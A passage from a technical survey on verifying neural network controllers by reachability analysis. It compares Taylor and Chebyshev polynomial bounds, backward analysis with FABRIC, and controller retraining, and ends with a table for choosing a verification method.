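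Reachable states are much harder to bound over long horizons. When the horizon was extended fivefold in a test with a quadrotor and a neural network controller, the computed sets grew without limit in 42 percent of the runs. In the other runs, they typically had 18.6 times the sampled volume. Splitting the ranges of roll, pitch and yaw reduced these figures to 24 percent and 6.2 times.

Taylor polynomials can also be poor approximations over wide sets. A Taylor series converges only up to the function's nearest singularity in the complex plane, which for tanh is π/2 ≈ 1.57 from zero. If a neuron's input ranges over [−2, 2], adding more terms around zero makes the approximation worse. *Chebyshev Polynomial Zonotope Abstractions for Certified Reachability of Learning-Enabled Systems* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) instead uses Chebyshev polynomials, which fit the function over the whole interval.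 For 1/(1 + 25x²) on [−1, 1] and polynomials of degree 10, the Taylor bound was 30 million times as wide as the true range, while the Chebyshev bound was 1.3 times as wide.

The difference was much smaller in feedback loops. With sigmoid or tanh controllers for the TORA cart, Chebyshev polynomials could handle initial sets up to 1.67 times as wide as Taylor polynomials could, and with a tanh controller for car following, only 1.05 times. There was no gain with ReLU controllers. But a small gain can decide whether a specification is proved. For an oscillator with nonlinear damping, the Taylor sets blew up at step 17 of 100, while the Chebyshev sets proved it.

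### Work backwards from the goal

The last few steps are often the slowest to analyse because the forward sets have become large. Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026), in *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, replace these steps with a backward analysis. FABRIC computes two sets for the time at which the forward analysis stops:

- an inner approximation of the states that are certain to reach the goal, which must contain the whole forward set
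- an outer approximation of the states that might reach the avoid set, which must not touch the forward set

The inner approximation must not include any state that misses the goal, because that would invalidate the proof. Reach-SDP computes only outer approximations, which can include extra states.

On a 50-step car problem, FABRIC replaced only the last three steps. For the largest of three networks, the forward analysis took 2,928 seconds, while FABRIC took 385 seconds to verify the goal condition and 409 seconds to verify the avoid condition. Verifying both conditions with FABRIC was therefore 3.7 times as fast as the forward analysis for this network, and it was about 2.2 times as fast for the other two. On the TORA cart, which is easy to analyse forwards, verifying both conditions with FABRIC took about eight times as long as the forward analysis alone. It took about twice as long for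 an aircraft with six state variables, a harder problem than the car, although verifying only the avoid condition was about 1.7 times as fast as the forward analysis.

### Retrain the controller

Changing the network can help more than changing the tool. Akinwande and colleagues trained a new controller for the TORA cart by imitating a model predictive controller. The new network had the same number of layers and neurons as the old one, but the verification time fell from 562 to 2 seconds and the final set's volume fell from 0.67 to 0.002.

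Shen and Chou train controllers to have small reachable sets by adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the widths of the computed sets. They begin with short horizons because the sets of an untrained network can grow extremely quickly. The resulting controllers had much tighter sets and tracked their targets only slightly less accurately. A retrained controller still needs a new analysis, and the engineer must check that it performs well enough.

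### Choosing a method

The limits in this table are rough judgements based on the experiments so far. "Uncertain variables" are the state variables whose starting values vary appreciably.

| Plant | Uncertain variables | Network | Steps | Time available | Try first | If it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| linear | up to 3 | ReLU, up to a few hundred neurons | up to 50 | seconds to minutes | Reach-LP with splitting | α,β-CROWN on all steps together |
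| linear | 4 to 12 | ReLU, up to about 70 neurons | up to 10 | minutes to hours | Reach-SDP with neuron ranges and selected pairs | joint programs over two or three steps |
| linear | any number | ReLU, up to about 20 switches over all steps | up to 10 | minutes | mixed-integer programming or hybrid zonotopes | relax the neurons with the smallest triangles |
| linear, many agents | up to 4 per agent | ReLU, up to about 70 neurons per agent | up to 10 | minutes to hours | one set of Reach-SDP programs per agent | facets for differences between agents |
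| linear | 4 to 12 | tanh, up to about 130 neurons | up to 10 | minutes | α,β-CROWN | Reach-SDP with fitted tanh constraints |
| nonlinear | up to 6 | ReLU, up to about 500 neurons | 10 to 50 | minutes to hours | polyhedral enclosures with joint steps | FABRIC |
| nonlinear | up to 6 | tanh or sigmoid | up to 100 | minutes | polynomial zonotopes with Taylor bounds | Chebyshev bounds |
| nonlinear | dozens | any type that CROWN can bound | up to 100 | about a second | Taylor models with CROWN on a GPU | splitting, then retraining |
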